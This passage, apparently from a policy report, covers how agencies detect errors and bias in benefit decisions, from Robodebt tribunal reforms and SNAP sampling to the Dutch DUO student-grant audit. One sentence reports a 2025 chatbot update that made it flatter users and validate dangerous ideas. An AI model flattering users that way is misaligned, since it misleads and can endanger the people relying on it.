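The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the department identify tribunal cases with significant legal or policy implications and raise them with senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal publish such decisions and that the government restore the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitored administrative law until it lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget.

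The law that created the new tribunal in 2024 put several of these ideas into effect. The tribunal must publish decisions that its president considers legally or administratively significant, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. The president can send an important case to a Guidance and Appeals Panel of senior members, whose rulings other members must normally take into account. The president's role also includes telling ministers, agencies and the restored Council about systemic issues in the tribunal's caseload. A minister or agency that is notified has three months to tell the Council what they have done or propose to do.

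*Identifying and notifying systemic issues* (Kyrou, 2026) defines a systemic issue as one that is common to a number of decisions, harms the people concerned, and arises because an agency repeatedly applies the same policy, practice or reading of the law. The tribunal finalises more than 65,000 cases a year under over 400 federal laws, so the president relies on members and staff to report possible issues. They can report only what appears in those cases. The tribunal did not detect the unlawful automated cancellations of job-seeker payments that later came to light.

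Kyrou believes that under the new law the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. That is plausible, since Carney's ruling was clear and the panel would have had to hear from the department. But each step depends on somebody choosing to take it. Kyrou acknowledges that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by settling the case in the applicant's favour, although the president could still have alerted ministers and the Council. An agency must reply to a notice but need not change anything. Publication also depends on the tribunal now, because second-tier social security hearings are no longer public. The tribunal had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July.

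### The first referral: income apportionment

The first notice, in December 2024, concerned income apportionment, a different way of calculating debts. Until December 2020, the law counted income in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" it. But a pay week often falls across two benefit fortnights. Suppose a shop assistant earns $700 in a week from Monday to Sunday, and her benefit fortnight ends on the Wednesday. If her payslip doesn't show which days she worked, nobody can tell how much she earned before the fortnight ended. Income apportionment spread the pay evenly across the seven days, putting $300 in the first fortnight and $400 in the second, even if she had worked only at the weekend.

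The legislation did not authorise income apportionment, according to Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026), which dates the practice from at least 2003 to 2020. The Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision* dates its start to the early 1990s and calls it a genuine misinterpretation of the law. Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) puts the number of people affected at up to 3 million. The department puts the median affected debt at $330. Few people would go through two stages of review over that amount, which may help explain why the practice lasted so long even though social security appeals are free.

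The test case was about what the department should do instead when it knew the date of a payment but not the days worked. Matthew Chaplin worked casually at a grocery store while on youth allowance in 2014–15, and reported his pay after tax instead of before tax. In 2019 the department told him he owed $911.98. An internal reviewer agreed, but the tribunal's first tier set that decision aside, and the department sought a second review. The department argued that the income should count in the fortnight when he received it, while Chaplin argued that it could not count at all.

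In August 2024 a three-member tribunal that included Kyrou rejected both arguments. It held that wages count from when a person becomes legally entitled to them, and that the law did not permit the department's reading. In Chaplin's case, the tribunal's method and the department's gave the same debt, $806.16. Chaplin appealed to the Federal Court, where the department again defended its reading. The department paused similar cases, but if someone asked for a decision anyway, it applied its own interpretation and not the tribunal's.

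In *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024*, Kyrou (2024) asked the Council to consider whether an agency should follow the tribunal's reading of a statute in later cases until someone overturns it. Kyrou stressed that the case did not involve Robodebt's averaging and that the department had acted in good faith. The Ombudsman had already published two reports on apportionment in 2023, so the notice did not reveal a hidden fault.

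The Council received responses from two ministers and the department, and decided not to inquire. The Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 31 March 2025* (2025) records the decision without giving reasons. The Council's *Meeting of ARC 19 May 2025* (2025) reports that it then chose to prepare general guidance on how agencies should implement rulings. The Council published the guidance on 23 June 2026, eighteen months after the notice.

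The dispute had ended six days earlier, when the High Court of Australia unanimously dismissed Chaplin's appeal in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026). The court held that such income counts in the fortnight when the person received it, as the department had argued. The ruling did not make the old apportionment method lawful. The department's secretary says people can apply for up to $600 for each eligible debt that apportionment affected (Lye, 2026).

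The outcome complicates the usual lesson from Robodebt, that agencies should simply obey tribunals. If the department had immediately applied the tribunal's reading to everyone, it would have applied a mistaken one. An agency that disagrees with a ruling can reasonably wait to apply it if it says so publicly, argues its case in court and stops pursuing the debts in the meantime. The department did most of this in the apportionment dispute but none of it in Robodebt. The referral itself did little to resolve the case.

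The second notice, the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025* (2025), concerns tax refunds that the tax office automatically takes to repay family benefits, even when the person already has an agreed repayment plan. A member of the tribunal's registry staff noticed the pattern. Both agencies say that taking a refund is not a reviewable decision, an obstacle many Robodebt recipients also faced, but the Council can still examine the practice. It agreed to inquire in November 2025 and was still doing so in July 2026.

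### Systemic measures or better individual review?

Carney concludes that the reforms have largely restored people's ability to challenge decisions about themselves but do too little about faults that affect many people at once. He considers the tribunal's new powers necessary but quite insufficient, because so few cases reach it. He also doubts that agencies will correct themselves while they are under pressure to find savings. He favours an independent body that continually monitors automated systems and can also take individual complaints, a version of the monitoring and audit body the royal commission recommended. He is wary of letting people challenge a system's whole design in an ordinary tribunal hearing, because this could overload the tribunal.

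Others have concentrated on improving individual review. National Legal Aid's *Submission to Administrative Review Council Social Security Inquiry* (2025) called for faster internal reviews with clearer reasons, and for the tribunal to refer all applicants to legal help. It also supported keeping both tiers of review, with an informal first tier where the government has no representative. These changes would help people with one-off problems, such as a clerk's typing error, that a body monitoring whole systems would probably never notice. Court challenges also need individual claimants, and one such challenge ended the use of Robodebt's method.

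But for systematic errors, requiring an agency to apply the result of a successful appeal to everyone affected would correct far more cases than a large increase in appeals. If legal help raised the appeal rate among people whose cases Agency A had decided wrongly from 2 to 10 per cent, and every appeal succeeded, 9,000 of its 10,000 errors would remain. If the errors shared a cause and the agency had this duty, one successful appeal could correct all 10,000.

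Carney's case for systemic measures is stronger on correcting errors than on detecting them. In Robodebt, the department had its lawyers' advice before the scheme began and hundreds of adverse rulings afterwards. The Ombudsman already had considerable powers but left its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. A new monitoring body might fail in the same way if it could only advise. It would need the power to publish its findings and to make an agency suspend a method or justify it in court.

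It would also need better evidence than appeals provide. Robodebt was unlawful regardless of how many debts were wrong, but for most systems the number of wrong decisions matters, and finding it requires checking decisions that nobody has challenged.

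## How can errors be found across all decisions, appealed or not?

Appeals are a skewed sample, so an agency that wants to know how often it is wrong has to choose the cases itself. The simplest way is to draw decisions at random, have officials decide each case again, and count how often the two decisions differ.

### Deciding a random sample again

If officials decide a random sample of 400 cases again and find 20 errors, the estimated error rate is 5 per cent. A different sample would have given a slightly different figure. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. Here the standard error is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 400, or 1.1 percentage points. The interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 3 to 7 per cent. An agency that makes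 100,000 decisions a year could therefore expect between 3,000 and 7,000 errors. The precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, so 400 cases give about the same precision for a country as for a city. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many cases.

A sample of this size measures common errors well but is likely to miss rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, the chance that 400 random cases include at least one affected decision is 1 minus 0.999 to the power of 400, or 33 per cent. The agency would need about 3,000 cases to raise that chance to 95 per cent, and reviewers might still mistake a single wrong decision among them for a clerk's slip.

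Agencies can improve their chances of finding errors by stratifying, which means dividing decisions into groups and sampling each group separately. Suppose the fault affects 100 of the 100,000 decisions, all among the 2,000 claimants who have two pensions. One in 20 decisions in that group is wrong, so a sample of 100 of them is more than 99 per cent likely to include an error and will include about five on average. To estimate the overall error rate, the agency then weights each group's result by the group's share of all decisions. The weakness is that somebody has to guess which groups are at risk. Good candidates are people covered by an exception in the statute or by a recent change in the law.

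The second decision also has to be more reliable than the first. As with internal review, the same software will repeat its mistakes, and an official who has seen the first answer may be swayed by it. If officials catch only 60 per cent of errors and never change a correct decision, a measured error rate of 5 per cent means a true rate of about 8 per cent. Officials should therefore work from the statute and fresh evidence, without seeing the original result.

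### Quality control of American food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income American households buy food, has had a standing sampling programme of this kind since at least the 1980s. States run the benefit and the federal government has historically paid for it. *§ 275.11 Sampling*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a state with a large caseload to draw at least 2,400 paid cases a year, or 1,020 if it promises not to dispute the result because of the smaller sample. The state also draws a separate sample of at least 680 or 800 refusals, suspensions and terminations. It selects cases every month and cannot replace a hard-to-reach household with an easier one.

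Under the eCFR's *§ 275.12 Review of active cases*, a reviewer reads the file of each paid household, normally interviews someone in person, and checks the facts with sources such as banks and payroll records if the household's documents are not enough. The reviewer then compares the correct benefit with the one the household received. For large states, federal reviewers aim to recheck 400 of the paid cases and 160 of the refusals, according to the eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring*, and a state that disagrees with a federal finding can ask for an arbitrator. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) uses regression to combine the state and federal findings, as USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* explains. In effect, it uses the cases that both teams reviewed to adjust the state's figure for the rest.

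USDA (2026) put the national SNAP payment error rate for the 2025 fiscal year at 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion. The rate counts both overpayments and underpayments, without offsetting one against the other. It is not a fraud rate, as *What to know about the SNAP PER* by APHSA, the association of state welfare agencies, notes. In a survey of state agencies, recipients and administrators appeared to be responsible for roughly equal shares of the errors, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026).

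Reviewers also give each error a code for its cause. There are codes for computer programming errors and for faulty "mass changes", in which a computer updates many cases at once. Several errors with one of these codes in the same month would be a good reason to check every similar case.

However, the official rate leaves out several kinds of error that matter for automated systems. In the 2024 fiscal year it included only errors above $56 a month, so a fault that underpaid every household by $50 would not have raised it. It also excludes errors in applying a new federal rule during the first 120 days, when new code is most likely to be wrong. Wrongful refusals go into a separate rate, and the federal check on them mainly tests whether the file supports the state's finding. Neither sample includes people who withdrew their applications before a decision, perhaps because of bad advice.

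The consequences attached to the error rate can distort it. States could earn bonuses for low rates and pay penalties for high ones. In 2015 the USDA's inspector general reported that in all eight states it visited, consultants or review committees had used methods to "mitigate" errors that reviewers found, instead of reporting them. It concluded that the process understated the error rate, and recommended considering a single review by the federal agency or a third party. The agency objected that the auditors had examined only 80 of 8,936 cases in one sample and 60 of 3,167 in another. The auditors replied that they had chosen the cases at random. The fraction sampled hardly matters when cases are chosen at random, although a sample of 80 does leave a wide margin of error.

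From October 2027, most states with error rates of 6 per cent or more will have to pay between 5 and 15 per cent of their benefit costs. States sample about 1,000 cases a year on average, according to the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways*, and have questioned whether that is enough. If 6 per cent of 1,000 sampled cases were wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points either way. The official rate counts dollars instead of cases, so its margin differs, but chance could still determine whether a state near the threshold has to pay. The law also delays cost-sharing for the states with the highest rates. OPB reports that a rate of at least 13.34 per cent in 2026 could postpone it until the 2030 fiscal year, which gives a state just above that figure a reason not to reduce its errors too soon.

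### A simulation of AI-assisted case review

Quality-control reviews measure errors after the state has paid. States can also have experienced staff check cases before payment, but they do not have enough staff to check every case. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways of choosing which cases to check. The simulation used public quality-control records for 2022 to 2024 from 48 states and the District of Columbia. It relied on assumptions about how well AI and human reviewers would perform, and no AI system read any case files.

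In the first approach, a statistical model trained on the 2022 and 2023 records ranked the 2024 households by their risk of error. Reviewers then searched the riskiest cases, spending 10 minutes on each category of information, such as earned income, with a 50 per cent chance of correcting the errors in it. In the second, a hypothetical AI tool compared the documents in each file with the data, the calculation and the written policy, and flagged specific discrepancies. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the tool would flag 80 per cent of the errors visible in a file, that 80 per cent of its flags would be right, and that each flag would take five minutes to check. Reviewers would correct 80 per cent of the real errors flagged, so they would fix only 64 per cent of the visible errors even if they checked every flag. In the third, reviewers checked flags first and then searched the riskiest unflagged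 cases.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started with error rates at or above 6 per cent, the combined approach brought 26 below that level, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. The exception was the District of Columbia, which needed to remove about 57 per cent of its error dollars, while the combined approach removed only 55 per cent. Where both worked, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time as the combined approach. In California, AI flags brought the rate below 6 per cent with about a tenth of the staff time that risk scores needed. In Massachusetts, AI flags never brought the rate below 6 per cent, because too many errors left no trace in the file. If an applicant does not mention a job, for example, the AI has nothing to compare.

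Much of the combined approach's cost advantage comes from assuming that reviewers correct 80 per cent of flagged errors but only 50 per cent of those they have to search for. When Chohlas-Wood assumed 80 per cent for both, using risk scores alone cost 2.8 times as much as the combined approach, down from seven times. The figure for flagged errors may also be optimistic. In the emissions experiment, people missed most of the figures that broke a definition, although they had no flags to guide them. If reviewers corrected 60 per cent of flagged errors, the combined approach would still bring 24 jurisdictions below the threshold.

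The costs exclude building the AI tool. The public records leave out ineligible households, so the starting rates are lower than the official ones. The simulation also did not measure delays, extra requests for documents or wrongful refusals. A state that tried the approach would still need its random sample to tell whether errors had fallen, because the cases that a model or an AI tool selects do not represent the rest.

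If a programming error caused a flagged mistake, correcting that household's payment would not fix the program. Someone would also have to report the mistake to the developers.

### Testing the code against the law

An agency can find many programming errors before anyone applies. Someone who knows the law invents cases and works out the lawful result of each by hand. The developers then run the cases through the program and compare the answers.

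In the heating allowance example, the city pays households whose monthly income, excluding disability pensions, is below 1,500. Suppose a new law lowers the limit to 1,400 from 1 July but lets households already receiving the allowance on 30 June keep the old limit until 31 December. The programmer forgets to exclude disability pensions and applies the new limit to everyone.

| Invented case | Lawful result | Program's result |
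|---|---|---|
| June: wages of 1,200 | Pay | Pay |
| June: wages of exactly 1,500 | Refuse | Refuse |
| June: wages of 1,200 and a disability pension of 500 | Pay | **Refuse** |
| August: wages of 1,450, new applicant | Refuse | Refuse |
| August: wages of 1,450, receiving the allowance since May | Pay | **Refuse** |
| January: the same household | Refuse | Refuse |

The program gives the right answer in four of the six cases, and a tester who wrote only those four would have approved it. The two failures also show the programmer where to look. As Citron recommended, the city should run all the cases before release and again after every change. It should keep the June cases after July, because it may still have to decide or review claims for June. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which experts keep a set of cases across versions so that an update cannot break a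 correct result unnoticed. But the tests cover only the situations the experts thought of.

A faulty program can also pass a test. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a tax program that should have granted a woman a $2,000 exemption for herself and another for her father. The program counted the father twice and left her out, so it still reached the correct total of $4,000. A case with no dependants, or with two, would probably have exposed the mistake. Testers can compare the intermediate steps as well as the final amount.

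Errors are harder to find if the tester misreads the law in the same way as the programmer. To address this, Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, coded South Korea's definition of a small or medium-sized company and compared the results with 10,901 annual statements in which listed companies disclosed their status. The definition changed in 2015, but a transitional provision let some companies keep their old status until March 2018. This provision is not in the main text of the statute, and adding it to the code raised agreement with the statements from 83–86 per cent to 89–90 per cent. Lawyers disagree about what happened to these companies after March 2018. The statements matched Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings gave different results.

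However, records of past decisions show what people did, which may not be what the law required. Australia's income apportionment lasted for many years, so a new program that repeated it would have matched the department's old decisions almost perfectly. Comparisons between old and new software have the same weakness. Ad Hoc's *Validating business rules and building confidence through tests* (2018) describes how this American contractor ran hundreds of cases through two versions of a tool for comparing health insurance plans. Such a comparison shows what the developers changed but can't reveal a mistake that both versions share.

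A good set of test cases can remain useful after the software it was written for is replaced. Researchers who built a replacement for the French tax authority's ageing system validated it against the authority's private tests, according to *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*. Bae reports that lawyers wrote those tests and that the new program passed all 476 usable cases for 2018.

Outsiders can test a program without seeing its code. *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (Escher and Banovic, 2020) examined a Pennsylvania website that tells people whether they are likely to qualify for benefits. The researchers created realistic households from census data and used a script to enter them into the website. They then compared its answers with those of a program they had written from the eligibility rules. The website told every test household that it did not qualify for subsidised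 child care, although at least 4.6 per cent potentially did. Appeals could not have revealed this error, because the website gave only advice and people had no formal decision to challenge. Testing realistic households also shows roughly how many people an error affects, which testing only unusual cases does not.

Tests of this kind work best for rules with one right answer. They cannot show whether a discretionary judgement was sound or a risk score was accurate. They also miss errors in the data, so a program can pass every test and still reject a woman's application because her employer reported the wrong wage.

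### Complaints as a running signal

People who never appeal may still complain, phone the agency or visit an advice centre. CPAG, a British charity that campaigns against child poverty, reviewed about 2,500 cases from its Early Warning System to compare how Universal Credit works with what the law requires. Reading cases closely can uncover faults that nobody thought to test for. But as reports accumulate, somebody has to decide whether they show a pattern or a coincidence.

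*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who went through the system. For example, disability pensioners might make up 10 per cent of applicants for the heating allowance. The city could tolerate overrepresentation up to a factor of, say, 1.5, and raise an alarm only if there was strong evidence that pensioners accounted for more than 15 per cent of complaints.

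An ordinary significance test would not work well here. If the city ran one every week with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it would eventually get one by luck. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which allow for repeated checking. One of them resembles a series of bets against the assumption that nothing is wrong. A score starts at 1, and each new complaint multiplies it by

1 + λ(x − βμ₀)

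Here x is 1 if the complaint comes from the group and 0 otherwise, μ₀ is the group's share of applicants (0.10), β is the tolerated factor (1.5), and λ is the size of the bet. If λ is 0.5, a pensioner's complaint multiplies the score by 1.425 and anyone else's multiplies it by 0.925. When 15 per cent of complaints come from pensioners, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score does not tend to rise. When 30 per cent come from pensioners, the score typically grows by about 5 per cent with each complaint.

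The alarm threshold is the number of groups divided by the acceptable chance of any false alarm. For 20 groups and a 10 per cent chance, it is 200. A score that starts at 1 and has no tendency to rise has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, so the chance of a false alarm across all 20 groups is at most 10 per cent, however long the city keeps checking. In this example, the score would pass 200 after about 100 complaints. Dai and colleagues' version adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive.

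They tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. With a tolerated factor of 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk. But this was a reconstruction, and the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. They also simulated complaints about mortgage refusals, using real applicant data. With a factor of 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after about 400 to 640 reports on average, depending on who complained. With a factor of 1.8, it needed about 4,600 to 16,400.

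An alarm shows that a group is overrepresented among complaints, but the group may not be wronged more often. If the city can assume that no group reports its problems more than 1.25 times as readily as the average, then overrepresentation by a factor of 1.75 means that the group suffers the problem at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average. The city cannot check that assumption from the complaint data. A newspaper article could prompt many pensioners to complain at once and set off an alarm even though the software had not changed. Reluctance to complain can instead hide a real problem. If pensioners suffer twice as many errors but are half as likely to report each one, their share of complaints equals their share of applicants, and the test raises no alarm.

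The test also misses a fault that affects every group equally, because each group's share stays the same while the total rises. An agency should also track complaints per 1,000 decisions. Formal appeals alone will usually be too few for the test. At the rate Carney estimated for Robodebt, 30 appeals from one group would represent about 60,000 wrong decisions.

Someone must also act on reports of errors. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that a reporting system should link particular findings to particular actions. They cite an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it flatter users and validate dangerous ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after complaints spread online. A wrong income limit for people with two pensions would affect fewer people and be harder to illustrate in a post, so an agency needs a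 way to collect reports of such errors and a rule for when to investigate or suspend decisions.

### Watching for sudden changes

An agency can also monitor the system without waiting for complaints. It records the system's inputs, its outputs and how often officials change the result, and investigates when any of these shifts by more than chance would explain.

If the city made 2,000 decisions a week and normally refused 160, chance alone would typically move the number of refusals by about 12. The city might investigate any week with fewer than 124 refusals or more than 196, since those limits are three times the usual variation from 160. An update that caused 240 refusals in a week would stand out, but a fault that wrongly refused one applicant in 1,000 would add only two a week, too few to notice. Separate charts for each reason for refusal and each type of income would reveal smaller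 faults, but with 50 charts, chance alone would cause about seven false alarms a year.

Changes in the inputs can give an earlier warning. If a payroll company started sending weekly wages instead of monthly ones, the average income on file would fall by about three-quarters overnight, and the program would begin paying people who did not qualify and would be unlikely to appeal. A sudden rise in overrides for one kind of claim can also reveal a fault that officials have noticed but not reported, although it may just mean a new manager has told staff to be more generous.

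Monitoring for change cannot find a fault that was there from the first day, because the faulty results become the normal level. It can also miss when correct software becomes wrong. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied a Dutch city's program for assessing welfare claims. Legal experts had validated the program's coded rules, but workshops with city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups still identified deterioration in the system's performance as a hazard.

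Decisions can become wrong when the law changes but the software does not, as when outdated software unlawfully cancelled Australian job seekers' payments. The charts may then look steady. When the heating allowance's income limit falls on 1 July, refusals of new applicants ought to rise, and the city can estimate by how much from the incomes already on file. If refusals don't rise, someone should check whether the program is still using the old limit.

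## How can bias be detected and removed?

An agency that monitors only a system's totals can miss that one group bears most of the system's mistakes. Finding such a pattern requires comparing groups, which many agencies cannot do directly because they do not record ethnicity. The audits of Dutch student-grant checks show one way around this problem. They covered more than 300,000 students and several stages of the process, from a computer's risk score to the students' objections.

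### The student-grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents get about €200 a month more than those who live at home, according to Dutch News' *10,000 students accused of grant fraud to be refunded*. From 2012 to 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, used a scoring rule to look for students who had only pretended to move out. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, published the rule in full:

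score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment for discrepancies in the recorded age)

The education factor runs from 1.2 for the most basic vocational courses to 0.8 for university. Younger students and those who live closer to their parents get more points. For example, a 20-year-old who lives six kilometres from her parents gets 65 points. Her score is 78 on one of the most basic vocational courses, but 52 at university. DUO treated scores of 60 or more as high risk.

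The rule did not use ethnicity or nationality. Officials went through the students in order of score, decided whom to check, and sent inspectors to their addresses. Almost 27,000 students received a visit over these years, and DUO accused nearly 10,000 of them of fraud.

In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that, according to 32 lawyers, 367 of their 376 student clients in these cases had a migration background, or more than 97 per cent. This was good reason to suspect bias but did not prove it. Students who hire a lawyer may differ from other accused students, and the figure does not show whether the pattern came from the score, the officials or the home visits. It also means little unless one knows what share of all grant recipients had a migration background.

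### Measuring a disparity

Three simple measures are enough for a first comparison between groups:

- selection rate = people selected in a group / everyone in the group
- ratio of selection rates = selection rate of group A / selection rate of group B
- false positive rate = people wrongly selected in a group / everyone in the group who did nothing wrong

The table applies them to two invented groups of students.

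| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| All students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misusing the grant, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Misusing the grant, not flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Entitled to the grant, flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Entitled to the grant, not flagged | 640 | 820 |
| Selection rate | 32% | 16% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 9% |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 50% |

The ratio of selection rates is 2.0, and an honest student in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Yet half of the flags in each group are correct, so someone who looked only at the last row would call the system fair.

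Better programming would not usually remove this conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that misuses the grant, *v* the share of flags that are right, and *t* the share of misuse that the system catches. Then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

In the table, *v* is 50 per cent and *t* is 80 per cent for both groups, but *p* is 20 per cent in group A and 10 per cent in group B, so the false positive rates have to differ. If the false positive rate were 20 per cent in both groups and the system still caught 80 per cent of misuse, it would wrongly flag 180 students in group B, and only 31 per cent of the flags there would be right. The measures can all be equal only if misuse is equally common in both groups or the system never flags an honest person. An agency therefore has to decide which inequality does more harm.

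### Disparities at each stage

DUO commissioned the foundation Algorithm Audit to examine the checks. The foundation's first report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), could not measure differences by migration background because the data were not yet available. The national statistics office supplied the data in May 2024, and Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares groups at each stage.

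Of the 248,650 students who received the grant in February 2014, 22 per cent had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent came from outside Europe. The scoring rule classed them as high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. It did so because course level and distance from parents acted as proxies, which are neutral-looking data that correlate strongly with a protected characteristic. Students with a non-European background made up 63 per cent of those on the most basic vocational courses but 13 per cent of those at university, and 42 per cent of those living within a kilometre of their parents but 11 per cent of those more than 50 kilometres away. Age had the opposite effect, because these students tended to be older and the rule gave older students fewer points, but this effect was too small to cancel out the other two.

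In 2019 the same ratio was 0.9, which looks like a slight advantage. It was this low because the rule gave a score of zero to students whose distance from their parents was unknown. Many were migrants whose parents' address DUO did not have. Without these students, the published counts give a ratio of about 1.4 compared with all other students. A single ratio for a broad group can hide opposite effects, in this case for migrants and for the Dutch-born children of migrants.

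The disparity grew when officials chose whom to visit. In 2014 they selected students with a non-European background 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin, and in 2019 the ratio was 3.6. These ratios include the effect of the score, since officials worked from the ranked list, but even among students in the high-risk classes the 2014 ratio was 5.5. Some of this could come from the ranking, because the students with the very highest scores were more likely to have a non-European background. But if officials had picked at random from the "very high" class alone, about 44 per cent of those selected would have had such a background, while the actual share among selected high-risk students was 74 per cent.

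The auditors found no evidence that individual officials were prejudiced, but they did not investigate how this part of the disparity arose. A strong clue in their first report is that students who shared a postcode with their parents had scores 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to be visited. The instructions told officials to look for students who lived near their parents or with relatives, so distance counted in both the score and the manual selection. The instructions also exempted student houses from visits. Officials could also see each student's name, which could have influenced them unconsciously.

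Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found no misuse. This ratio is based on everyone in each group, while false positive rates are based only on those entitled to the grant. If misuse is rare in both groups, as random checks suggest it was overall, the ratio of the false positive rates is almost the same.

The data could not show whether the home visits themselves were biased. Ad Valvas' *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* reports that DUO did not need hard evidence to withdraw a grant and that a few conversations with neighbours were sometimes enough. The agency lost one in four of the court cases that students brought.

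Between 79 and 85 per cent of the students who filed objections with DUO in the years studied had a non-European background. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, and Algorithm Audit found no bias at this stage. However, equal success rates could also result from two biases that offset each other, one in the accusations and one in the handling of objections. If inspectors had wrongly accused one group more often, a fair procedure might have upheld more of that group's objections.

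### Why an agency needs a random comparison group

The published figures could also be used to defend DUO. DUO found misuse by about 60 per cent of the students with a non-European background whom inspectors visited in 2014, and by about 16 per cent of the other students visited. A defender could argue that officials had good reasons to visit the first group and visited the others on much weaker evidence.

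The argument depends on the findings of misuse being correct, which nobody could test. It also leaves out the students whom inspectors never visited. Suppose 4 per cent of students misuse the grant in each of two equally large groups, and inspectors visit 1,000 students chosen at random from one group and 100 from the other. They will find about 40 cases in the first group and 4 in the second. In the agency's records, misuse will appear ten times as common in the first group, and if a developer uses these records to set the weights in a new scoring rule, inspectors will visit that group even more. Algorithm Audit calls this a magnifying-glass effect. DUO had set its weights in 2010 using data on 934 students, and no record survives of how it chose the comparison group.

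Random checks avoid the problem. DUO carried out 387 in 2014 and found misuse in 3.6 per cent of cases, and 293 in 2017, when it found misuse in 3.8 per cent. Its targeted checks found misuse in 38.9 per cent of cases in 2014 and 35.3 per cent in 2019. The score and the officials together were therefore much better than random selection at finding what DUO counted as misuse.

The random checks also let the auditors test each of the rule's three criteria. Some distance categories were consistently linked to misuse, but age was not. Type of education had a significant link in 2014 but not in 2017, which Algorithm Audit considered too inconsistent to justify using it. A sample of this size could easily miss a modest link, so the results do not prove that education and age were useless, but they do show that DUO lacked evidence for these two criteria.

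The samples were far too small to compare misuse between groups. The sample of 387 would include about 85 students with a non-European background, and there were only about 14 cases of misuse. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 4.5 percentage points, more than the overall rate of misuse. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between misuse rates of 3 and 6 per cent, DUO would need about 2,600 random visits, nearly as many as all the targeted visits in 2014. About 1,500 would be enough if half the sample came from each group, but DUO could not draw such a sample without knowing each student's background.

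### Testing without data on ethnicity

The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, makes an exception where such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But the Act probably does not cover a hand-written rule like DUO's, so the agency might not be able to rely on the exception.

DUO solved this by sending its records to the statistics office, which linked them to the countries where the students and their parents were born. The office returned only totals, such as the number of students with a non-European background in each risk class. It did this for 1,401 groups, rounded the figures to the nearest ten and published nothing about groups of fewer than ten people, so DUO and the auditors never saw any individual's background. This is the most reliable method tried on the system, but it requires a country to have good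 population records, and the first audit appeared before the data were ready. The auditors also had to use the office's categories, which count the grandchildren of migrants as Dutch.

A quicker method is to estimate people's background from their postcode. The accounting firm PwC did this for the education ministry and concluded only that it could not be certain DUO had treated like cases alike. Algorithm Audit rejected the method as unsound. It can detect that officials target certain neighbourhoods, but not that they target certain people within a neighbourhood. For example, if 40 of the 100 students in a neighbourhood have a migration background and officials select ten students, a postcode analysis will estimate that four of the ten have a migration background, even if all of them do.

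Holstege and colleagues tried a method that needs no information about background. A program searches for groups of similar people whom the system treats differently. The researchers chose to compare whether the rule classed students as high risk. The program started with all students in one group and split it in two, so that the students in each part resembled each other in education, age and distance from their parents. It then repeatedly split the group in which the outcome varied most, as long as both parts stayed above a minimum size. Finally, the researchers tested the differences between the groups on a fifth of the data, which the program had not used to form them. This matters because, in simulated data without any bias, the program still produced groups that seemed to differ until the researchers tested them on fresh data.

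Applied to 214,599 students from 2014, the method produced three groups:

| Typical students | Classed as high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---:|---:|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 19% | 17% |
| Mainly vocational students, closer to their parents | 50% | 41% |

The group that the rule treated most harshly also had the largest share of students with a non-European background, which suggests that the method can find a real problem. But the researchers needed the statistics office's data to calculate the last column. Without that data, someone would have had to suspect a connection between vocational education, distance and migration.

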